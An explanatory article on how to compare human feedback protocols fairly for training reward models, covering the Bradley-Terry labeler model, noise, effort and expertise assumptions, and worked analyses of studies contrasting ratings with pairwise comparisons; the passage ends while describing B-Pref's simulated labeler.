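# Comparing human feedback protocols fairly: noise, effort and expertise assumptions about the labeler

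## What a comparison of feedback protocols assumes about the person

Human feedback is information people give about an AI system's behavior, which developers use to train the system or check its work. Developers rely on it when nobody can write down in advance what good behavior is. For example, there is no formula for what makes a summary faithful or a reply helpful, but a person who reads two summaries can often tell which is better.

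People can give feedback in several ways. They can score an output, choose between two outputs, do the task themselves, correct the system's work, or judge an argument between AI systems. A *feedback protocol* is a fixed procedure that specifies what a person sees, what question they answer, and how their answer is used to train or check the system.

Papers often report that one feedback protocol is more efficient than another. Such a result depends on both the protocols and the assumed or simulated labeler, including how often that person errs, how much work an answer takes, and what the person knows. If the labeler is more capable under one protocol than under the other, the better score may have little to do with the protocol.

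### How a label becomes training

The best-known use of these protocols is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides it into three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's questions, then collect human preferences and train a reward model on them, and finally optimize the language model against the reward model's scores.

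In the middle step, the language model first writes two answers to the same question. A *labeler*, either a person or a program standing in for one, reads both and picks the better one. That choice is a *label*. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) reviews projects that collected anywhere from tens to millions of labels. Developers use the labels to train the *reward model*, a second model that takes in a question and an answer and returns one number, a prediction of how good a person would find the answer.

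The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. People never read most of these answers. If labelers consistently prefer confident wrong answers to hesitant right ones, the reward model learns the same preference, and the training algorithm optimizes for it. RLHF is now one part of a longer training process that also includes imitating example answers and practicing on tasks with checkable results.

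Comparing two answers is only one way for a person to give feedback. A *rating* attaches a number or a category to a single output, such as 7 out of 10 or a thumbs-up. A *comparison* asks which of two outputs is better, sometimes with "equal" as a permitted answer. In a *demonstration*, the person performs the task so that the system can learn from the example, and in a *correction*, the person improves something the system did. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) defines all four in roughly these terms. In *assisted judging*, AI systems help the labeler before the verdict, for example with a critique that lists the faults in an answer or a debate in which two systems argue for opposite answers. A labeler who decides after hearing such arguments or criticism is a *judge*.

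A protocol also includes how an answer is used in training, which can affect how useful the answer is. Metz and colleagues, for example, turned each demonstration into a comparison rather than having their reward model imitate it. The demonstration was the winner and a stretch of random behavior was the loser. They chose random behavior because it worked better in their experiments than other imperfect behavior.

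### A formula for a fallible labeler

Most of this research describes the labeler with the *Bradley-Terry model*, a formula from 1952 for the outcome of paired comparisons. With a term for the labeler's reliability, it reads:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · (r(A) − r(B))))

P(A over B) is the chance that the labeler picks output A over output B, r(A) and r(B) are rewards that stand for how good the two outputs really are, and exp is the exponential function. The better A is relative to B, the more likely the labeler is to choose it, and β, the *rationality coefficient*, sets how steeply that chance rises. At β = 0, the labeler chooses at random. When the rewards differ by 1, a labeler with β = 1 picks the better output 73% of the time, and one with β = 2 picks it 88% of the time. As β goes to infinity, the chance of a mistake goes to zero.

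The *flip rate*, ε, is a simpler measure of the same thing. It is the share of comparisons in which the labeler picks the worse item. Labelers make more mistakes on close pairs, so ε depends on which pairs they see, whereas a single β covers both close and distant pairs.

But multiplying every reward by ten and dividing β by ten leaves the formula's predicted choices unchanged. Goldberger and Rudi (2026), in *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, make the same point about a closely related model: answers alone cannot determine both the scale of quality and the evaluator's accuracy, so the analyst has to fix one of them. Saying that two protocols have the same β therefore means little unless both measure reward on the same scale.

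Researchers have also applied the formula to feedback other than comparisons. A demonstration, for instance, is modeled as a series of choices among all the actions open to the person, with better actions exponentially more likely. Using the same formula for very different protocols makes it easy to give them all the same value of β. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, found that earlier work mostly did this, either by leaving β out, which amounts to setting it to 1, or by picking one fixed value for every type of feedback.

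### Noise, effort and expertise

A *labeler assumption* is whatever a comparison takes for granted about the person under a given protocol. It can concern noise, effort or expertise.

The noise assumption specifies how often and how badly labels depart from the true quality of the outputs. Perfect accuracy is also a noise assumption, though it is easy to miss. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that comparisons leave strictly less uncertainty about the reward than demonstrations or corrections do. The proof treats each answer as a hard constraint that eliminates every reward function contradicting it. The theorem holds for a labeler who never errs, but a real labeler's first mistake could eliminate the true reward.

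Noise is also hard to observe. Two people can disagree about an answer because they want different things from it, so an unusual label is not necessarily a mistake, as *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) stresses. Lindner (2023) objects in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions* that most methods assume fixed preferences and a constant noise level, while real feedback varies with the person, the setting, prior knowledge and energy.

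The effort assumption is about how much time, money and attention a label takes. A study that gives each protocol the same number of labels treats a thumbs-up, a comparison of two long essays and a full demonstration as equally demanding, usually without saying so. Ghosal and colleagues modeled how reliable people are under each type of feedback, but acknowledged that they had left out the time and mental strain.

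Changing the unit of effort can even reverse a result. The proof just described considers everything a person could express by comparing any two courses of behavior. Ghosal and colleagues measured how much one well-chosen question reveals, and found demonstrations the most informative for a highly reliable person. The two results are compatible because they measure effort differently, and neither shows how much can be learned from an hour of a person's time.

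Labels are also less noisy when labelers put in more effort. *DxHF* (2025), which presents an interface that breaks long answers into separate claims, starts from the observation that some crowd workers judge carefully while others rush. The same worker can be more careful at some times than at others, so a study that records errors but not time may credit the protocol for accuracy that came from workers' patience.

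The expertise assumption covers what the person knows and can do. Kaufmann and colleagues list as one advantage of passive judging that the person doesn't need the skill to demonstrate the task. For example, someone can recognize a good backflip without being able to perform one. But judging can be hard too, and they cite work on language models in which people favored assertive answers over factual ones, because facts are hard to check without outside help.

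A simulation's code can assume an expert labeler without the paper saying so. A *simulated labeler* is a program that produces labels from a known true reward, usually with errors added. In the experiments of Metz and colleagues, the simulated demonstrations came from the best-performing trained agents, and the program kept a correction only if it scored higher than the original behavior. Even before noise is added, this setup assumes a person who performs the task very well and whose corrections never make the behavior worse. Many projects cannot hire such a person.

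### Why unequal is not the same as unfair

An *asymmetric assumption* is an assumption about the labeler, such as β, cost or skill, that differs between the protocols under comparison. It is unfair only when no measurement supports the difference, because people may really be better at one protocol than at another. Kaufmann and colleagues write that comparisons are generally easier to supply than ratings, and some human studies find closer agreement between labelers who compare than between labelers who rate. If comparisons do have this advantage, a study that assumes equal noise for both protocols will hide it.

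Using the same β for every type of feedback can also mislead, because the value chosen may determine which type looks best. Ghosal and colleagues gave a simulated person the same β for every type and measured which taught the system most per question. Demonstrations taught the most at high β, and comparisons did at low β. A demonstrator chooses among all possible courses of action, many of which reveal little about the reward, and a very unreliable demonstrator often picks one of those. A comparison offers only two options, and the system can choose an informative pair.

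A fair comparison should measure the labeler under each protocol and use the measured values. The usual way to do this is with a *calibration task*, a small set of items with known answers. In their user study, Ghosal and colleagues told seven people which reward to pursue, and each person gave five comparisons and five demonstrations for each of five rewards. To learn each reward, the system first estimated the person's β from their feedback on the other four. Using this estimate instead of the default of 1 improved results for demonstrations and did no harm for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The gain was especially large when the system could choose which type of feedback to request.

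The study had a very small sample of seven people, and it deliberately made demonstrations hard by using slippery controls. It is decent evidence that measuring β is useful, but no evidence that comparisons beat demonstrations in general.

If β can't be measured, their simulations favor guessing low. A β that is too high makes the system overconfident, and it treats the person's mistakes as preferences. A β that is too low does less harm, because even when the person makes no mistakes, the true reward is still among the best explanations of the answers. This advice is about learning from noisy labels, and it doesn't justify guessing low for a rival protocol and high for a favored one.

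Goldberger and Rudi study how to pick the best few items from a large pool with a limited budget of human evaluations. They explicitly assume that ratings and comparisons differ in accuracy and in how much of the budget they use. In their basic simulations, a rating is correct 75% of the time and a comparison 85% of the time, and a comparison uses either 2 or 3 units of budget. They cite earlier human studies to justify assuming these differences, but the specific values are simulation settings.

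Because the settings are stated explicitly, readers can see how much the results depend on them. At a cost of 2, comparisons alone did about as well as the best mix of ratings and comparisons. Raising the cost to 3 increased the loss (the quality given up by selecting the wrong items) by 57% to 167% for comparisons alone and by 43% to 88% for the mix. Another test made the method underestimate the evaluators' accuracy. When the true accuracies were 85% and 90%, the loss in the two larger of three test cases was 41% and 74% higher than for a version that used the true values.

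### One person, two winners

A simple calculation shows how the choice of unit, and then an unequal noise assumption, can each determine which protocol looks better. Suppose two answers differ in quality by 1, and each time a person looks at an answer, their impression equals its true quality plus independent Gaussian (bell-curve) noise with standard deviation 1. The task is to put the two answers in the right order. Under the rating protocol, the person reports each impression as a number. Under the comparison protocol, the person forms an impression of both answers and names the one that seemed better.

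The first case is six ratings, three for each answer. Averaging three ratings shrinks the noise to 1/√3, and the difference between the two averages has a standard deviation of √(2/3), or about 0.82. The true gap of 1 is 1.22 times that, so the averages are in the right order 89.0% of the time.

Each comparison uses two fresh impressions, whose difference has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The person picks the better answer 76.0% of the time, so the flip rate is 24.0%. The majority result of six comparisons, with ties decided by a coin toss, gives the right order 90.7% of the time, so comparisons do better.

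But six comparisons require reading twelve answers, while six ratings require reading only six. The same amount of reading allows three comparisons. The chance that all three are right is 43.9% and the chance that exactly two are right is 41.6%, so the chance that at least two are right is 85.5%. Ratings now win, even though the person is the same, because the budget counts answers read instead of labels.

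Comparisons do worse than ratings when labelers read the same amount, because each comparison records only the direction of a difference and not its size. The calculation favors ratings by assuming that people report impressions as exact numbers on a steady scale. Real people round, drift and use scales differently, which is a reason to measure the noise in ratings.

If the comparisons now have a fixed 10% error rate and the ratings stay the same, three comparisons reach 97.2% accuracy. This error rate has been common in simulations since a 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues.

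| Feedback on the pair | Answers read | Correct order |
|---|---|---|
| Six ratings | 6 | 89.0% |
| Six comparisons | 12 | 90.7% |
| Three comparisons | 6 | 85.5% |
| Three comparisons, fixed 10% error | 6 | 97.2% |
| Six ratings, with noise reduced to match the 10% error | 6 | 98.7% |

For this pair, a 10% flip rate describes a much sharper person, even though it sounds like a modest allowance for human error. Cutting the flip rate from 24% to 10% is equivalent to reducing the noise in each impression from 1 to about 0.55, or raising β from about 1.15 to 2.2. If the ratings come from the same sharper person, they reach 98.7% and lead again, as the last row shows. Comparisons appeared to win by eight percentage points only because they were assumed to come from a sharper person than the ratings.

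The 10% figure could still be right. The original person would err at that rate on an easier pair, with a gap of about 1.8, and measurement might show that people form clearer impressions when they see two answers side by side. But which protocol does better depends heavily on the flip rate. Three comparisons match six ratings at a flip rate of about 21%. This is the *break-even point*, the value of an assumption at which two protocols perform equally well. The original flip rate was 24%. Distinguishing that from 21% with any confidence takes a calibration task of several hundred comparisons, so a study that tested its labelers on thirty pairs could not tell which protocol was better.

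Anyone who runs or checks a comparison of feedback protocols can examine its assumptions in the order they enter. They can start with noise, using human data on how accurately people rate and compare, and then check how a simulated labeler uses those figures. Next are how much human effort each label takes, how labelers are chosen, and who works under which protocol. If AI assistance is involved, what the judge sees and what help each side gets also matter. So does the researchers' own labor, since a protocol refined for months has an advantage over one set up in an afternoon. The researcher can then vary these assumptions and report whether the ranking of protocols changes. Arguing about *oversight efficiency*, or how much correct supervision a protocol yields for a stated amount of human time, money or expertise, makes sense only after these steps.

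## Setting the noise: ratings against comparisons

A study that tests ratings against comparisons needs an error rate for each. Using the same rate for both assumes that the person giving ratings and the person making comparisons differ in ability. The size of that difference can be calculated with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to separate how clearly someone perceives a difference from how they report it.

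### One person, two error rates

Suppose every item leaves a noisy impression on the labeler, and good items leave a better impression on average than bad ones. The *sensitivity*, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two averages divided by the standard deviation of the noise. At d′ = 1, the impressions of good and bad items overlap a lot.

This person might see items one at a time, half of them good, and call each one good or bad. The best cutoff is midway between the two averages, half a standard deviation from each. The person is then right Φ(0.5) ≈ 69% of the time, where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x.

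If the same person sees a good item next to a bad one and picks the one that seems better, the choice depends on the full distance between the averages, but both impressions add noise. The person is right Φ(1/√2) = 76% of the time, as in the six-ratings example.

The same person therefore has an error rate of 31% on single items and 24% on pairs. A simulation that used 24% for both would need a person with d′ = 1.41 for the single items. Using the same error rate for both protocols always gives the single-item protocol a labeler who is √2 times as sensitive, or 41% more. For example, a 10% error rate requires a d′ of 2.56 on single items and 1.81 on pairs.

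Unequal accuracies for ratings and comparisons can come closer to describing one labeler than equal ones. Goldberger and Rudi's basic simulations use accuracies of 75% for ratings and 85% for comparisons. If the ratings are two-way verdicts on single items, these accuracies correspond to d′ values of 1.35 and 1.47, so they describe nearly the same labeler.

Single-item verdicts also depend on where the labeler puts the cutoff. If a labeler with d′ = 1 is too strict by half a standard deviation, accuracy falls from 69% to 67%, and a full standard deviation lowers it to 62%. Numerical ratings have the same problem, because one labeler's 4 can be another's 3. Comparisons avoid it, since the labeler applies the same standard to both items.

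A reasonable default is to pick one d′ and derive both error rates from it. This still assumes that people form equally clear impressions under both protocols, which only an experiment with people can check.

### Seven tasks on Mechanical Turk

Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, ran such an experiment on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk. For each of seven tasks, they recruited 100 workers and randomly assigned each worker to a rating version or a comparison version. Both versions paid 20 cents. In one task, workers either estimated the ages of ten people from photographs or saw the photographs in pairs and judged who was older. The other tasks concerned the areas of circles, distances between American cities, spelling mistakes in paragraphs, the pitch of piano notes, advertising taglines, and the relevance of image search results.

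To compare the two versions, the researchers turned the ratings into comparisons. If a worker guessed that one person was 40 and the next was 35, that counted as judging the first person older. A tie counted as half an error. Taglines and search results have no correct answers, so for those two tasks "error" means how often workers disagreed with each other.

*Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) gives revised figures. The table shows these, with the 2014 figure in parentheses where it differs. Times are medians for a whole task.

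| Task | Error, comparing | Error, rating | Seconds, comparing | Seconds, rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle areas | 6% | 17% (18%) | 98 | 181 |
| Ages | 13% | 17% | 31 | 70 |
| City distances | 17% | 20% (46%) | 84 | 144 (305) |
| Spelling mistakes | 40% | 42% (46%) | 316 (144) | 525 |
| Piano notes | 20% | 29% (31%) | 66 | 134 |
| Taglines | 44% (29%) | 42% (31%) | 251 | 342 |
| Search relevance | 31% (22%) | 35% (27%) | 105 | 185 |

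For circles and piano notes, the two error columns clearly differ by more than chance, which wouldn't happen if people compared two items by silently rating both and subtracting. One plausible reason for the difference is that side-by-side impressions share some noise, such as from the worker's mood or a bad screen, which cancels out in the comparison. Another is that rating requires the extra step of turning an impression into a number, which can add its own error.

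The evidence is much weaker for the other tasks, where the gap is between two and four percentage points and in one case favors ratings. Each version had about 50 workers, so even if each worker had judged nine pairs of photographs, the four-point gap for ages would be only about 1.7 standard errors. The case for comparisons looked stronger in the 2014 table than it was, mainly because of the 46% error rate for rating distances.

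In the experiment, a worker who looks at two circles and picks the bigger one is making a new observation, which can have less noise than ratings of those circles would have had. This answers the argument that ratings must be at least as informative as comparisons because anyone can sort a set of ratings and read off every comparison. The mathematical version of that argument is the *data-processing inequality*, a theorem that processing data cannot add information about whatever produced it. Here the theorem applies only to comparisons that someone computes from ratings.

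The table favors ratings in one respect, because subtracting two ratings by the same worker removes that worker's leniency or strictness. When a reward model is trained on pooled ratings from many people, those differences between workers remain unless its developers correct for them.

Rating also took 1.4 to 2.3 times as long as comparing in all seven tasks. Comparing saved time mainly because workers answered one question for every two photographs instead of one for each. If each photograph appeared in one pair, workers in the age task gave ten ratings in 70 seconds or five comparisons in 31, which is about 7 seconds per rating and 6 per comparison.

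### How much less noise comparisons need

A rating returns a number and a comparison only a choice between two options, so comparisons need lower noise to compete. Shah and colleagues derived bounds on how much lower. They consider n labels spread evenly over d items, or over all pairs of items. A rating is the item's true quality plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ_c. In a comparison, the person goes by the true difference plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ_o. All qualities lie between −B and B. For the best possible estimation method in its worst case, the average squared error per item is:

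Ratings: σ_c² · d/n

Comparisons: between 0.0008 · κ · σ_o² · d/n and (5/κ²) · σ_o² · d/n

Here κ = Φ(2B/σ_o) · (1 − Φ(2B/σ_o)), the chance of getting the most lopsided possible pair right multiplied by the chance of getting it wrong. It has a maximum of 1/4, when even that pair is a toss-up, and approaches zero as the answer becomes certain. The upper bound grows as κ shrinks, because a comparison with a certain outcome reveals little about the size of the difference. For example, someone who prefers A to B every time might think A is somewhat better or enormously better.

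Both errors are proportional to d/n, so, up to constant factors, collecting more labels or adding items doesn't change which protocol has the lower error. That depends on σ_c, σ_o and B, so a small calibration task can inform a much larger project.

But the constants are too loose to locate the threshold. Even with κ at its most favorable value, the theorem only guarantees that comparisons win when σ_c² is more than 80 times σ_o², and that ratings win when σ_c² is less than 0.0002 times σ_o². These bounds differ by a factor of 400,000, and every realistic labeler falls between them. Shah and colleagues acknowledge in the 2015 paper that they leave the exact boundary open.

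For many items of nearly equal quality, the standard large-sample formula gives an average squared error from comparisons of about (π/4) · σ_o² · d/n. This equals the error from ratings when the comparison noise σ_o is 1.13 times the rating noise σ_c. If a comparison is just two independent impressions, σ_o is 1.41 σ_c, and ratings are more accurate. With the same number of labels, comparisons are more accurate only if people are at least about 20% less noisy when comparing than two separate impressions would imply.

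In the six-ratings example, six comparisons beat six ratings because there were only two items. Half of the information in the ratings then concerns the pair's average quality, which doesn't help to put the items in order. With two items the break-even point is σ_o = 1.60 σ_c, and an ordinary person's σ_o is below that, so comparisons work better. The same person does better with ratings once there are three or more items.

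If we treat all pairs in a task as equally far apart, the error rates in the table give rough estimates of σ_o/σ_c for people of 0.87 for circles, 0.93 for piano notes, 1.13 for spelling, 1.20 for ages and 1.25 for distances. The break-even point for tasks of this size is between 1.15 and 1.21. Comparisons are clearly better for circles and notes, but the other three estimates are too close to the break-even point to show which method is better. If the budget counts items looked at instead of labels, the break-even point falls to between 0.81 and 0.85, and comparisons don't break even in any of the five tasks.

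The lower error rate for direct comparisons shows only that σ_o is below 1.41 σ_c, because subtracting two ratings gives noise of √2 · σ_c. Shah and colleagues drew a stronger conclusion from the same table, that σ_o is generally smaller than σ_c, but this doesn't follow. A σ_o between 1.2 σ_c and 1.41 σ_c would fit the finding and still favor ratings.

They also estimated the true answers from each kind of data in three tasks, drawing five workers at a time from each pool. Lower squared error is better, and a rank correlation of 1 means the estimated order matches the true order exactly.

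| Task | Squared error, comparing | Squared error, rating | Rank correlation, comparing | Rank correlation, rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistakes | 0.358 | 0.350 | 0.277 | 0.129 |
| City distances | 0.168 | 0.330 | 0.547 | 0.085 |
| Piano notes | 0.444 | 0.508 | 0.513 | 0.304 |

On the spelling task, ratings had a slightly lower squared error than comparisons, but the reported margins (±0.035 for comparisons and ±0.045 for ratings) are too wide to separate the two. The rating version also took longer, at 525 seconds against 316 for the comparison version (144 in the 2014 table). Comparisons did better on rank correlation. A project that only needs to put outputs in order could reasonably choose comparisons here, but neither protocol is clearly better for a project that needs the sizes of the differences.

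The 2014 analysis measured squared error in a way that helps comparisons. Before scoring each set of estimates, it rescaled them to run from −1 to 1, to imitate a user who already knows the range of the true answers. This supplies comparisons with information about the range that ratings already contain.

The result for distances is hard to trust. Ratings that misorder only 20% of pairs should give a rank correlation far above 0.085, which is close to what a random order would give. An error rate of 46% would fit much better. The estimates are identical in the 2014 and 2015 papers even though the error rate changed, so they may come from the data behind the older error rate.

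In 2014, Shah and colleagues recommended running a calibration task under each protocol before choosing one, but with only "a few samples." That is too few, because several of the gaps in their table are three percentage points or smaller, and measuring an error rate near 20% to within three points takes about 680 independent answers.

### A proof that comparisons win

In *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2023) looked for a theoretical explanation of why systems trained on comparisons had done so well. In a contextual bandit problem, a learner sees a situation, picks one action and receives a reward, like a chatbot scored on a single reply. The learner in their study has a fixed set of human feedback and can't ask for more. They measured how much reward it loses by not always picking the best action.

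The rating model allows the person to distort the reward. A rating is h(r, ε), where r is the true reward, ε is Gaussian noise and h is a function that can be nonlinear. The average rating, h̄(r), must increase with r, so the person still ranks the actions correctly on average. The main example uses h̄(r) = r². True rewards of 0.1 and 0.2 then get average ratings of 0.01 and 0.04, so the gap between them shrinks from 0.10 to 0.03.

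This distortion slows learning. Averaging n ratings shrinks the error in h̄(r) in proportion to 1/√n, but near zero, an error of 0.01 in r² can correspond to an error of 0.1 in r. In the worst case, the learner's loss therefore shrinks no faster than 1/n^(1/4), even if the data cover every action equally, so halving it takes at least 16 times as many ratings.

Ji and colleagues constructed a case with patchier data in which the loss never goes away. It has very many bad actions with hardly any ratings each, and a few of these get very high ratings by luck. The learner marks down actions with few ratings, but not by enough, because it is given only the variance of the noise and not how often extreme values occur.

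The model for comparisons is Bradley-Terry with the true rewards and β = 1, so the labeler's answers are noisy but not distorted. The loss now shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes only four times as many comparisons. That is a much better rate, but for 100 combinations of situation and action, with rewards between 0 and 1, part of the bound is multiplied by about 22,000. The bound is therefore too loose to show that comparisons would outperform ratings with a realistic number of labels.

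So the advantage comes from comparing a person who bends the scale with one who doesn't. Ji and colleagues recognized this and changed the comparison model to match, replacing r with h̄(r) in the Bradley-Terry formula. They then took the simplest possible problem, one situation with two actions, and counted how many labels identify the better action with a given confidence. Their Theorem 5 states that

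n_rate / n_pref < 0.25 · σ²

where n_rate and n_pref are the numbers of ratings and comparisons, and σ² is the variance of the rating noise. If this is correct, ratings need fewer labels whenever σ² is 4 or less. They concluded that comparisons have no provable advantage when bias and noise are equally strong in both protocols.

### What "equally strong" noise means

The bias is the same in both models, but it's less clear that the noise is. With β = 1 and average ratings between 0 and 1, the comparison model fixes how often the person errs. Even when one action has an average rating of 1 and the other 0, the person picks the worse one 1/(1 + e) = 27% of the time. When the average ratings differ by 0.1, the error rate is 47.5%. The rating model doesn't fix the amount of noise, since σ² can be anything.

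We can check the constant in the theorem by hand. Let Δ be the gap between the two actions' average ratings and δ the acceptable chance of choosing the wrong action. Suppose there are n ratings, half for each action.

1. The difference between the two averages has mean Δ and variance 4σ²/n. The chance that it has the wrong sign is roughly exp(−nΔ²/(8σ²)), so the learner needs about 8σ² · ln(1/δ)/Δ² ratings.
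2. A comparison picks the better action with probability of about 1/2 + Δ/4 when Δ is small. The chance that the majority of n comparisons is wrong is roughly exp(−nΔ²/8), so the learner needs about 8 · ln(1/δ)/Δ² comparisons.
3. The ratio is σ², and the break-even point is σ² = 1.

This is four times the theorem's upper limit on the ratio. Exact probabilities give the same answer. With σ² = 1 and Δ = 1, being right 95% of the time takes 12 ratings or 11 comparisons, while the theorem's limit implies fewer than three ratings. The published proof drops a factor of 4 when it applies a standard inequality to the ratings, and it counts the ratings for one action as if they were the total. It also uses a loose bound for comparisons, which overstates the number needed by a factor of about two.

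The corrected ratio allows a fairer test of "equally strong," which can naturally mean that the same person gives both kinds of labels with equally clear impressions. If that person rates each action once, the ratings must put the two actions with the widest gap in the wrong order 27% of the time to match the comparisons. This happens at σ² = 1.3, where the person needs about a fifth fewer comparisons than ratings but has to look at more items, as in the six-ratings example. At σ² = 4, which Ji and colleagues treated as the break-even point, single ratings get that pair wrong 36% of the time, so the person giving them is a noticeably worse labeler than the one giving comparisons.

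Another natural assumption is that people can only give ratings between 0 and 1. The variance of such a rating can't exceed 0.25, so by the same calculation ratings need at most about a quarter as many labels as comparisons. Ratings have this advantage only because β = 1 on such a narrow scale describes someone who is very bad at comparing pairs. A person with σ² = 0.25 would have a β of about 2.3 when comparing, and would misjudge the widest gap less than 10% of the time.

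Either protocol can therefore do better in this model, depending on σ². The point about bias still holds after the correction. If both protocols share the same distortion, both need a number of labels proportional to 1/Δ², and the distortion cancels out of the ratio. Learning from ratings was slower in the first part of the paper because only the ratings were distorted.

In Ji and colleagues' theory, comparisons have no advantage over ratings when bias and noise are equal. Since comparisons work better in practice, they considered it reasonable to believe that people are less biased and less uncertain when comparing than when rating. They took this as support for the standard Bradley-Terry model.

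This inference is weak, because the success of a chatbot trained on comparisons doesn't show that ratings from the same people, for the same money, would have done worse. Comparisons could also have worked better because labelers need less training to give them, because they avoid disagreements over what a 4 means, or because developers spent more time improving methods that use them. Ji and colleagues model a single annotator, so their analysis leaves out differences between people's scales. With the corrected constant, comparisons can have a small advantage even under equal noise, which makes their success less puzzling.

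Practical success is even weaker evidence for the exact shape of the Bradley-Terry curve, since a learner can rank two actions correctly with a badly misspecified formula. In *Sign-SZPO*, Zhang and Ying call it arguably restrictive to assume a known formula linking rewards to choices, because human preferences are complex, and they study how to learn without one. The Mechanical Turk experiments are better evidence about noise than the success of chatbots, because they tested people under both protocols. They support Ji and colleagues' belief for some tasks and don't settle it for others.

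### Fifteen experts who did both

Experts judging quality are very different from Mechanical Turk workers judging circles. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026), specialists in traditional Chinese painting used both protocols on the same 150 paintings, which were divided into three categories with five experts each. The experts judged brush technique, color, composition, artistic conception and overall quality. For ratings, they gave each painting a whole number from 1 to 5 on each of these. For comparisons, they chose the better of two paintings or declared a tie, covering 612 of the 1,225 possible pairs in each category.

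The researchers took some care to be fair to ratings. Before rating, experts studied reference paintings that illustrated each score and could look at them again at any time. Both protocols used the same rubric.

Experts agreed more when they compared paintings than when they rated them. Kendall's W, which measures agreement among several rankings and runs from 0 to 1, was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. Agreement was higher for comparisons in 14 of the 15 combinations of category and quality. Comparisons were also better at separating paintings that the experts had sorted into high, medium and low tiers in discussion, succeeding 92% of the time, against 86% for ratings.

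But the experts put far more work into the comparisons, spending around 108 hours in total on them and 7 hours on the ratings. On each quality, an expert's ranking by ratings used one number per painting, while the ranking by comparisons used about 24 judgments involving each painting. Averaging 24 judgments removes noise, so the comparisons should give a higher W even if a single comparison is no better than a single rating. Zhao and colleagues write that control experiments with equal numbers of judgments confirm the advantage of comparisons. The appendices they cite compare agreement on individual pairs and vary the number of experts, but neither analysis reduces the number of comparisons to match the number of ratings.

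The analysis of individual pairs is still the most useful part of the study for setting noise. As in the Mechanical Turk study, the researchers converted ratings into comparisons, using the same 612 pairs. Fleiss' κ, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.373 for direct comparisons and 0.306 for converted ratings. All five experts agreed on 42.4% of pairs when comparing and 28.7% when rating. Comparisons had the higher κ in 12 of the 15 combinations. Comparisons therefore have a modest advantage per judgment.

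Part of the gap probably comes from the five-point scale. With only five scores for fifty paintings, ties are unavoidable, and some experts barely used the middle of the scale. The share of scores that were 1 or 5 ranged from 10% to 81% across experts. An expert at 81% gives tied scores to about a third of all pairs, whereas no expert declared a tie in more than 25.7% of comparisons. A tie from one expert and a win from another counts as disagreement, even if both saw the same difference. A 100-point scale might have narrowed the gap.

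The order of the work also favored comparisons. Every expert rated all the paintings first, rested for two days, and then compared them. By then they knew the paintings and had practiced applying the criteria. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge they can't rule out that familiarity had an effect. Having half of the experts compare first would have let them measure it.

Agreement among the five experts also doesn't show that they are accurate, because they may share a preference for a famous style, and no one knows the true quality of a painting. The repeated questions come closer to measuring the flip rate. Experts saw 30 pairs twice and gave the same answer between 78.3% and 93.3% of the time, depending on the expert. If we ignore ties and assume that the two answers are independent, this implies that experts depart from their own usual choice in at least 3% to 12% of comparisons. They also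 rated ten paintings twice, but the paper doesn't report how consistent those ratings were, so there is no matching figure for ratings.

Comparisons rank paintings but, unlike ratings, don't show whether the best one is excellent or only the best of a poor set. Zhao and colleagues converted comparisons into scores from 1 to 5 by two different methods. The scores differed by 0.157 on average when a few consistently rated paintings fixed the scale, and by 0.282 without them.

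The study also shows that comparing protocols by number of experts can mislead about the time they take. Zhao and colleagues describe one expert's comparisons as comparable to three experts' ratings. The one expert's ranking correlated at 0.860 with the ranking from all five experts' comparisons, and the three experts' ranking correlated at 0.910 with the ranking from all five experts' ratings. At the average pace, one expert's comparisons took about 7.2 hours, and three experts' ratings took about 1.4 hours in total. The correlations are with different rankings, so they don't prove that ratings were better. But they give no reason to spend five times as many hours on comparisons if the goal is a stable ranking.

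## Simulated labelers: why equal settings do not mean an equal person

The fifteen painting experts spent about 115 hours judging 150 paintings. Few research groups can pay for that much work every time they change a training method, which is why many test their methods on simulated labelers instead.

In a typical simulation, researchers choose a task that already has a scoring rule, such as a video game or a simulated robot that earns reward for walking. They hide the score from the agent, the AI system learning the task. A program that can see the score then answers the questions a person would answer, for example by picking whichever of two short clips has the higher total reward.

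*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) uses simulated labelers because they answer immediately and because the known reward lets researchers measure exactly how well the trained agent does. Some of its experiments use 10,000 comparisons per training run and ten runs per setting. The contractors hired for *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) took 3 to 5 seconds per comparison. At that pace, people would need 83 to 139 hours to label the data for one method on one task.

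In a simulation, the researchers decide how good the labeler is. Giving every protocol the same settings does not guarantee a fair comparison, because the same number can describe very different people under different protocols.

### Where the usual settings come from

The simplest simulated labeler never makes mistakes. Christiano and colleagues trained agents on robotics tasks and Atari games using one that always preferred the clip with the higher total reward.

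The simulated labeler in this paper made no errors, though researchers also trace the 10% error rate to the paper. The figure comes from the method for training the reward model, where Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random, because people sometimes slip even when one clip is clearly better. A random answer is right half the time, so this amounts to a 5% error rate on easy pairs. Metz and colleagues describe it as a 10% chance of swapping the label, which doubles the error rate. In the earlier example with two answers, three comparisons give the right order 97.2% of the time at an error rate of 10% and 99.3% at 5%.

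A real 10% flip rate appears in B-Pref, a benchmark for methods that learn from comparisons. Lee and colleagues considered a perfect labeler unrealistic, so they wrote a program with adjustable flaws. Given two clips, it follows these steps:

1. If neither clip's total reward reaches a minimum, skip the question.
2. If the two totals are nearly the same, answer "equal."
3. Otherwise, pick a clip using the Bradley-Terry formula with a chosen β. A discount factor, γ, can give the early part of each clip less weight.
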